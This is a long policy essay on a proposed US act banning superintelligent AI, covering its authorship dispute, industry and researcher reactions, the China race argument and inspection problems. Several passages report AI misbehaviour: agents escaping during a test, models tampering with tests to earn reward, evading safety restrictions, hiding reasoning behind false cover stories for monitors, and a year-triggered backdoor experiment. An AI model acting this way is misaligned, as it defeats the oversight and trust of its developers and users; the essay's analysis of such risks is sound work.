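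The Act's pause could protect established AI companies from new competitors. Training a model at the Act's threshold takes about 7 million hours of an H100 chip's time. At two or three dollars an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the final training run would cost $14 million to $21 million. Staff and failed experiments would add a lot to that, but a well-funded startup could afford it. The pause would stop the startup from training such a model, while an established company might keep selling the models it had already trained. The pause has no end date, so this protection could last for years.

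The objection that the Act would protect established companies from challengers assumes that those companies' models stay legal. If Reason is right that today's leading models already have forbidden traits, the companies with the most capable systems would be the first to break the law, and smaller firms with weaker models would have a better chance of surviving. A critic therefore can't fully argue both that the Act bans the leading models and that it favors the companies that own them.

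After the pause, the argument about costs would apply in full, because the cost of charters, plans and approvals would burden the smallest developers most. The Act would be especially hard on open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if testers discover a forbidden trait, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Each of those people might then be committing a crime under the ban on possession.

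Defenders of regulation reply that the market is already concentrated without it. Karpf describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' money. A regulated market should be compared with that one, and the sponsors could make it favour small firms by charging fees in proportion to revenue or paying for the safety tests themselves. This answers the objection about costs well, but it is weaker on regulatory capture, because the largest companies will always have the most lobbyists and the most experts to lend to the regulator. Cappelletti noted that Trump's resistance to greater oversight had put him at odds with Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, and when the heads of the leading firms ask for rules, it is reasonable to wonder whose interests the rules will serve.

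Any licensing system brings costs and a risk of regulatory capture. The Act adds an open-ended pause, which could entrench the leading companies even if its regulator were perfectly honest.

### Did a London campaign group write the bill?

Bolt (2026) made a different accusation on 15 September in *Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Wasn't Actually Drafted in the US*. Townhall's summary of the article says the bill "was drafted in London". The supposed author is ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI says its founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti, who wants governments to ban superintelligence now.

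The headline of Bolt's article, which the Baltimore radio station WCBM reprinted as *You Won’t Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written*, goes further than the text. In the text, Bolt says that ControlAI wrote a British bill and "consulted on" the American one through its US arm. The stronger claim comes from X posts that Bolt reproduces, in which Sayer Ji wrote that ControlAI had admitted to TIME magazine that it drafted Sanders's bill. Perrigo (2026) covered both bills for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sentence that Ji quotes from TIME contradicts Ji's claim, because it describes ControlAI as a group that "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one".

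ControlAI's public statements fit TIME's account. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group takes credit for the British text, which it wrote with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported the group's authorship on 7 September, the day before the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the bill. ControlAI claims no credit for the American bill in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. That isn't conclusive, since a London-based group might prefer to keep quiet about writing American legislation.

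Ji also pointed out that both bills combine a national ban, a national authority to decide what the ban covers, and a push for a global treaty. This is weak evidence of a common author, because anyone who wanted to ban superintelligence would need somebody to enforce the ban and some way to deal with other countries.

A better clue appeared after Bolt's article, when the Act's text was released on 23 September. The text bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a term the sponsors had not used in their press release. ControlAI says its British draft would "monitor and restrict the precursors" to superintelligent AI. The overlap suggests that ControlAI's advice influenced the substance of the Act, but it doesn't show that ControlAI wrote it, and the word "precursor" could also have come from the wider debate about AI safety.

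Bolt complains that the sponsors did not at first disclose ControlAI's role, and their 3 September press release does not mention the group. Congress does not require sponsors to name the people who helped with a bill, and outside groups often supply drafts to legislators. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation, has been writing model bills for state lawmakers since the 1970s. Sanders and Casar could still have avoided this criticism by naming their advisers, which would have been especially fitting for a bill promoted on the principle that the public should decide the future of AI.

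The foreign connection is also weaker than "London" makes it sound. Sobel's bill was a private member's bill, not British government policy, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, put ControlAI's mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about three quarters of them in the United States and the rest in Britain.

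Finally, Ji is suspicious of ControlAI's funding. The only publicly named donor Ji could find is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who, Ji says, is an observer on its board. If Ji means to suggest that Anthropic is behind the Act, it would be strange for the company to back a law that could put it out of business and wipe out Tallinn's investment.

Who wrote the Act matters only for this bill, and mostly for judging how candid its sponsors have been. ControlAI also supports Lieu's much narrower kill-switch bill, which has backers in both parties, so if ControlAI's involvement discredited the Act, it would discredit that bill too.

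### Conservatives who want strict limits

Glenn Beck, whose outlet published Haskins's column, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, almost a year before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, organised the statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bannon also signed it.

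Signing the statement does not commit Beck to supporting the Act. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and strong public support for building it, whereas the Act's ban is permanent. They also did not ask for a new department, a pause on other advanced systems or prison sentences. A conservative could sign the statement and still agree with all of Haskins's column.

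Beck has attacked Sanders over a different AI proposal, the public wealth fund that Sanders put forward in June. The fund would have given the government half ownership of the biggest AI companies. Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* reported that Beck called it Sanders's worst idea ever. Beck objected to state ownership, and the Act would not give the government a share in any company.

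Before the Act came out, The Blaze had also published *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column by a self-described advocate of limited government and free markets who was surprised to agree with Sanders. The column says the real divide is between citizens and "the systems built to control them", not between left and right. But a reader with that view could oppose the Act as easily as support it, depending on whether they see a Department of Artificial Intelligence as a defence against such systems or as another one.

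Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has gone further than most of his party in seeking to regulate AI. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), whose computing threshold is ten times that of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. It would put the programme in the existing Department of Energy rather than create a new cabinet department, but it would still give the federal government a say over which systems reach the public.

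## How did AI companies, their employees and safety researchers respond?

Some leaders of AI companies support Hawley's idea that the government should test the most powerful AI before its release. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By mid-September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed that the field should slow down. They said so within days of Sanders and Casar's announcement, but they asked for much milder measures than those in the Act.

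Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call, in reporting the bill's launch, quotes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or any other company on it. Casar's remark about objections from the technology industry suggests, however, that some people there had voiced their opposition. The companies had little to gain from fighting the bill publicly, because it was unlikely to pass. Executives who had just warned that AI could endanger humanity would also have looked foolish attacking a senator who agreed with them.

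### ITIF's objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation and has taken donations from large technology companies, objected on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He had only the press release and the page of bullet points to work from.

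Castro argued mainly that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of better AI, which could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices for American families. He thought it senseless to give these up while politicians were promising to make life more affordable. He considered the benefits already tangible and many of the worst risks still speculative. He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of stronger systems, and he warned that a ban would give China an advantage.

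How much Americans would lose depends on how much AI the Act would stop. If it banned only superintelligence, they would keep the tools whose benefits Castro calls tangible and lose only what a superintelligence might add. A long pause would also delay the next generation of ordinary models. If the list of forbidden traits covers models already in use, as Reason argued after the text came out, the losses would be larger than Castro could have known on 3 September.

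Castro's alternative, to develop stronger systems and make them safe at the same time, is harder to defend because it works only if safety research keeps up. Nine days after his statement, Amodei argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, which would hardly be necessary if safety research were keeping up.

### What the chief executives asked for

Amodei made that argument in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026), Altman replied that he agreed about pacing the frontier, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Such agreement doesn't commit anyone to much. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and four months later he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI.

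The more detailed requests predate the Act. In his June essay, Amodei worried that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay that would have frontier models tested for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. The same month, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By July, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed on regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now accepted the need for third-party testing.

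Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international safety standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

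Some of these requests overlap with the Act. Amodei's request about biological weapons concerns the same danger as one of the Act's six forbidden traits, and OpenAI's proposed organisation could slow development, as the pause would. But a company could comply with all these requests and still build superintelligence if it went carefully, which the Act would forbid. This is the most important difference for OpenAI, since Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to turn its aim to superintelligence.

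Amodei's proposal would also have the government intervene later than the Act would. In June he asked for a government power to block deployments, whereas the Act covers development, possession and internal use. That power would not have prevented the July break-in, and mandatory testing might not have either, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped.

The Security Council was unlikely to adopt binding rules. The United States has a veto there, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Amodei had also proposed legislation at home, so he is less open than other executives to the cynical criticism that they lose nothing by requesting rules their own government will block.

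Both men promised the Council that their companies would slow down if they had to. Altman said OpenAI had done so before without waiting for its rivals. There is some evidence for this, since he told a podcast in July that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. A model that goes on sale in September finished most of its training earlier, so the releases do not show that the promises were insincere. But each company still decides for itself when slowing down is necessary, which is the same weakness Sanders and Casar saw in the companies' earlier pledges.

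Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the others altogether. In July he argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and he was surprised that the discussion was so full of doom, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). The Act would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, so it would not give a few institutions a monopoly, but it would still conflict with Zuckerberg's wish for people to have it.

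### Would the pause solve the companies' own problem?

The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a standard model of why people may fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because the danger grows. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

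A law can change this by punishing racing. With a penalty of 2 points, racing would bring 2 or −1 and slowing down would still bring 3 or 0, so both companies would slow down. The Act's penalties are far heavier and would apply to every American company at once. An executive who says he would gladly slow down if his competitors did the same therefore has a reason to want something like the Act's pause.

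He might still object that the law could not bind his foreign competitors, or that the pause has no end date. He might also want to slow down only to reach superintelligence safely, and a permanent ban would stop him from reaching it at all. These objections are reasonable from a company's point of view, but they concern particular features of the bill and don't show that voluntary restraint would achieve the same result as a law.

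Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI was not trapped in a race. If he is right, OpenAI chooses how fast it develops AI and could slow down without a law. Otherwise, his promise to slow down is worth much less, and the argument for making every company slow down together is stronger.

### Employees who endorsed the bill

Some employees of the companies the Act would restrict supported it, and Cappelletti names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, thought the present course would most probably end in an existential catastrophe and welcomed a ban "for the foreseeable future".

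Cappelletti writes that "a number of" current employees and experts signed in support but gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how much support the bill has inside the companies. The bill could close an employee's company and send colleagues to prison, so some employees may agree with it but keep quiet. The employees who did sign have more to lose than most supporters, which is a good reason to think they are sincere.

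In the remarks Cappelletti quotes, their reasons concern superintelligence itself, and neither man discusses the new department, the company charters or the penalties for recklessness. Scholz's wish also extends only to the "foreseeable future", while the ban would be permanent, though someone who shares his wish could sensibly support a permanent ban if no closer option were available.

### A larger group with a smaller request

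Eight weeks before the bill's text came out, far more employees signed a weaker statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Semafor counted 1,224 the next day. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

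Many of the signatories were senior. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Meta's chief executive was arguing against a slowdown that same week. The Standard noted in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* that Altman did not sign, although Semafor reported that OpenAI backed the petition as a company.

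People who signed this were asking for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. These might include ways to check how much computing power a data centre is using, and for what, without exposing a company's secrets. Governments would need something like that before they could trust one another to keep an agreement. The Act would impose an immediate halt on American companies alone, whether or not these tools existed. A signatory could consistently consider that halt either reckless or overdue.

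The two documents also differ on automated AI development, which is roughly what the Act's research trait describes. The petitioners wanted to be able to control its speed, but the Act would ban systems capable of it.

Some of them wanted more than the petition asked for. Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down", Gao wrote. Gao's view of the danger is close to the sponsors' view, but Gao was calling for coordination, and did so more than a month before the Act existed.

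On September 6th, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and quitting the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

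Sam Marks, one of Coxon's colleagues, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors for the companies' decision to carry on. He added that researchers have no reliable way to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour.

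If Marks is right about seniority, ignorance is a poor explanation for the alarm, since senior staff know the most about the unreleased systems. They also tend to own the most shares, and a reputation for building powerful technology can raise the value of their shares. But a reputation for having lost control of that technology probably doesn't raise it, and Coxon gave up his job.

### Doubts about unreleased models

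Two months after the bill's text came out, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

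Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model works by trial and error and receives a reward for completing a task. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, including cheating. For example, a coding model might tamper with the test that checks a program instead of repairing the program. More capable models find more ways to cheat, and some get round safety restrictions in the process.

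Researchers have tried to catch such behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than humans would be able to deceive their developers, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

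This strengthens the case for the Act's ban but creates a problem for the department that would enforce it. Before approving an advanced system, officials would have to establish that it had none of the six forbidden traits. A model that can mislead the people who trained it could probably mislead a government inspector, who would know it less well. The department could therefore approve dangerous systems by mistake. If it recognised that risk, it might approve nothing, and the halt would continue long after the formal pause ended.

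Mills also described a debate over keeping future frontier models inside the companies. A company could use such a model itself and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. The Act's ban on internal use would prevent this for any model with a forbidden trait. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a good reason for that rule: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

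Anthropic's view in November of where the danger begins was closer to that of Sanders and Casar than Amodei's had been in June, when he asked for a power over deployment. The company and the two sponsors still disagree about who should decide what to do about the danger. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and the sponsors give the same reason for taking the decision away from executives.

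The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report cannot show what most staff think. Employees who want a company to stop training also do not necessarily want this law. An engineer might hope that Anthropic will halt its next training run and still fear a law that could send engineers to prison for the last one. Altman had praised a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Such limits go further than a promise by one company, but they could take many forms that involve no permanent ban.

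### Why some safety advocates held back

The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence but did not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". On 2 September, the day before the Act was announced, Steinhauser had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition between their countries.

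Steinhauser is a Republican strategist, and anyone trying to win Republicans over to AI safety has a reason to keep some distance from Sanders, which may have influenced Steinhauser's wording. But he also disagrees with the sponsors on substance, because he prefers a deal between the two governments and they would halt American development without waiting for one.

Other safety groups, including ControlAI, which consulted on the bill, want at least as much as the Act would deliver. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, produced the 2025 draft treaty with the narrower definition of superintelligence. The treaty is stricter than the Act on computing power. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold, and that limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3. But the institute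 designed the treaty for many countries to adopt together, and meant it to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

A researcher could therefore think the Act too lax about computing power and too blunt in banning superintelligence for good.

The list of forbidden traits creates a more practical problem for AI safety researchers, because some of them build deceptive models on purpose. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This hidden behaviour persisted after standard safety training. Researchers use experiments like this to learn whether their safety methods work.

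Because the capacity to deceive is one of the forbidden traits, running that experiment would have been a crime under the Act unless safety research was exempt, possibly even with models far too small for the pause to cover. Researchers could not rely on removing the deceptive behaviour afterwards to comply, because the experiment showed that standard training can fail to remove it. The sponsors could solve much of this by letting the new department license research on dangerous traits under secure conditions. The department would need such research anyway to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

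### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Beck and Bannon signed in October 2025, has more famous supporters than the Act. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that the Future of Life Institute's accompanying polling showed general public agreement. The "godfathers" are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed the statement when it launched.

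Signing the earlier statement was not an endorsement of the Act, which Sanders and Casar announced more than ten months later. Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call names anyone from Nolan's headline as a backer of the bill. Bannon appeared at the same conference as Sanders, but that isn't an endorsement either. Hinton and Bengio may well favour the Act, but their signatures don't establish that they do.

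The statement and the Act share a goal, but the signatories did not say who would judge whether their two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific agreement and public support, had been met. This vagueness helped people with very different politics to sign, because nobody had to accept a particular regulator or punishment. A bill has to specify such details, and each choice Sanders and Casar made gave some signatories a reason not to support it.

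The Act's ban would be "permanent" only until a later Congress voted to repeal it and a president agreed, so the Act and the statement differ less than the word suggests. Scientists who became convinced that superintelligence was safe would have to persuade elected politicians to change the law, which is at least a rough test of public support. However, politicians could keep the ban after both of the statement's conditions had been met, or repeal it before either had.

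## Would an American ban hand the lead to China?

Critics who agree on little else about the Act say it would help China. Daniel Castro gave the fullest version of this argument in the ITIF statement of 3 September. He argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give up a decisive lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The objection applies equally to the later bill, since neither the ban nor the pause is conditional on China doing the same.

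The argument against a ban is that if America stops developing superintelligence and China does not, China will get it first, so the danger will remain and Beijing will gain the advantage. This assumes that China would continue after America stopped, and that it is close enough for an American halt to decide who gets there first. It also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it, since otherwise building it first would bring no advantage.

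### Would China carry on?

Left to themselves, Chinese companies would almost certainly take the lead if America banned superintelligence. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. An agreement with the best-known Chinese companies could therefore leave out the most important one.

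The Chinese government could stop the country's AI companies if it wanted to. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. It is much harder to say what Xi Jinping would want after an American halt. He would have less reason to fear an American superintelligence, but a better chance of overtaking the United States. Castro is probably right that China would not stop simply because America did, but the Act would also have the American government seek an agreement.

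### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models varied widely in 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described Chinese advances in July that had increased pressure on American rivals. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In October China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By late November the trend had reversed, and Ahmed (2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

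The 3% figure is the least useful of these. Test scores bunch together as models approach full marks, and a percentage doesn't measure how long the weaker side would need to catch up.

The technology commentator Michael Parekh also put the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained the change by pointing to three American resources that Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which were used to train Chinese ones (a practice called distillation). In November, Washington and the American companies moved to block all three.

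Parekh's explanation is more relevant to the Act than the number of months. In the 1 December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that people should ask what the gap would look like if America slowed down. They distinguish the abilities that Chinese developers build themselves from those they derive from the United States. Companies can usually copy faster than they can invent, so if American development stopped, Chinese companies would catch up quickly at first but then have no newer American models to learn from.

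Even so, the pause could easily last longer than nine months. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence took as long, Chinese developers might well catch up with today's American models before the pause ended. They would then have to continue alone, with far fewer chips, to reach superintelligence first.

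### The shortage of chips

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. One 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the site has the computing power of roughly 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

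That puts Horinger roughly two years behind. The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the power of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. At that rate, a fourteenfold gap is just under four doublings, or about 27 months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is less than one doubling in more than a year.

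China is held back by the difficulty of making enough good chips, not by a lack of electricity. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) think its boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap. But Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) multiplied the two shortfalls and expected Huawei to produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

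Even large-scale smuggling would probably leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. AI chips need a special fast memory, and Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total computing output would then be about 99 times Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have 11 times as much as before, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

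Buying finished chips would help China much more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The American lead therefore depends partly on export policy, which a president can change.

A shortage of chips would also not stop China from building a model that the Act forbids in America. If Horinger's chips ran as efficiently as H100s usually do, the site could reach the Act's pause threshold of 10^25 operations in less than four days. China could certainly exceed the Act's limits, but there is much weaker evidence that it could take the lead and go on to build superintelligence within a year or two.

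### Can the winner control it?

Trump thinks the winner of the AI race takes everything, and he told the United Nations that America was leading China "by a lot", as Roll Call reported. If the lead is that large, America can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Sanders rejects the idea that the race has a prize. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said in a statement quoted by Stan.

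A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two men disagree. Suppose an American superintelligence under human control is worth 50 points to the United States, a Chinese one costs it 50, and one that escapes control costs it 1,000, whoever built it. Suppose also that America wins if it races, and that both countries run the same risk of losing control. The expected results for America are:

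| Risk of losing control | America races | America stops; China has a 50% chance of building it | America stops; China certainly builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −55 | −72.5 | −145 |
| 20% | −160 | −120 | −240 |

If China is certain to build superintelligence anyway, America does better by racing at either level of risk. If China might not manage it, America does better by stopping once the risk of losing control passes about 13%. For someone who thinks losing control would be ten times worse, at 10,000 points, that threshold drops to about 1.5%.

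The race argument is therefore strongest if China will succeed whatever America does. The shortage of chips is a good reason to doubt that for at least the next few years, but a weaker one over decades, and the Act's ban has no end date. Racing may also raise the risk itself, because it leaves companies less time for safety work. The table leaves out this effect, which favours the sponsors.

### Ban first or treaty first?

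The best part of Sanders and Casar's reply to the objection is the export controls in their summary of the Act, since China lacks chips and the controls don't need its consent. Sanders's March bill on data centres went further in one respect. It would have tied exports of advanced chips to whether the receiving country had its own AI safeguards, which would have given governments that wanted the chips a reason to pass such laws. The summary of the Act includes no such incentive.

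For the longer term, the sponsors rely on diplomacy. Sanders cited Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev as a model, telling Cappelletti that "we can do that again now". He presumably meant the treaty of December 1987, which abolished the two countries' medium-range land-based missiles. It is a good example of rivals giving up weapons they both wanted, but Reagan began putting new missiles into Western Europe in 1983 and later traded them for the Soviet ones, rather than disarming first. That is closer to the "enforceable, verifiable" deal that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants than to a halt by one side.

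Other presidents have restricted weapons before rivals agreed to do the same, with mixed results. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too, and within two months he had a treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but had no inspections, then secretly expanded its own programme.

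Casar responded to people who wanted an international agreement first by saying that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments. His argument applies to companies that want to regulate themselves, but not to people who would accept a binding law as soon as China accepted one.

He could instead have pointed to the July break-in, which involved no Chinese developer. An American law might have prevented it, but a treaty with China would not have. The break-in is a good argument for regulating American laboratories now, but a weaker one for halting them indefinitely. The sponsors could also borrow Kennedy's condition by starting the pause at once and letting it lapse if China has not joined after a fixed period.

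### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents met twice in the three months after Sanders and Casar announced the Act. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would be useful if a system escaped from a laboratory in one country into computers in the other, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

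The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

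A supporter of the Act could argue that nobody can keep a superintelligence under human control, so China's phrase already rules one out. Trump evidently reads the phrase differently, because he wants America to win the race to build one. Since August the governments have agreed to talk, but they have published nothing an inspector could check.

### What inspectors would have to check

On the day the Act's text came out, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, called for something more modest. "We urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards," he said in a statement that Roll Call quoted. Inspections are the hard part of any agreement, whether it bans superintelligence or only slows its development.

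Finding the largest data centres is fairly easy. Cottier and Bye did it with commercial satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat it could shed, and therefore how much power its computers could use. They ruled out one part of the Horinger campus because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. In one image, coloured "ghosts" showed that the fans were turning. But their 90% range for the site's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and a photograph of a roof cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

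ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs better information to know how China uses its computing power, and proposes rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. Those rules would help with American chips, but for Chinese chips, inspectors would need access to the data centres and to records of what each machine has done.

The Act's threshold would make their job especially difficult, because 800 H100s could reach it in a year. That is about 1% of Horinger's capacity, small enough to hide in an ordinary commercial building. A run a hundred times larger would occupy all of Horinger for about a year, and satellites would have a good chance of spotting the site. An agreement aimed at the largest projects would therefore be much easier to police than one that copied the Act's pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial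 Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a lower limit, which 80 H100s could reach in a year. To enforce that limit, governments would have to track the chips themselves, including those already smuggled.

Inspectors would have to test a finished model to find out whether it had one of the Act's forbidden traits, because they couldn't learn this by counting chips. Neither government is likely to welcome foreign experts examining its most valuable systems.

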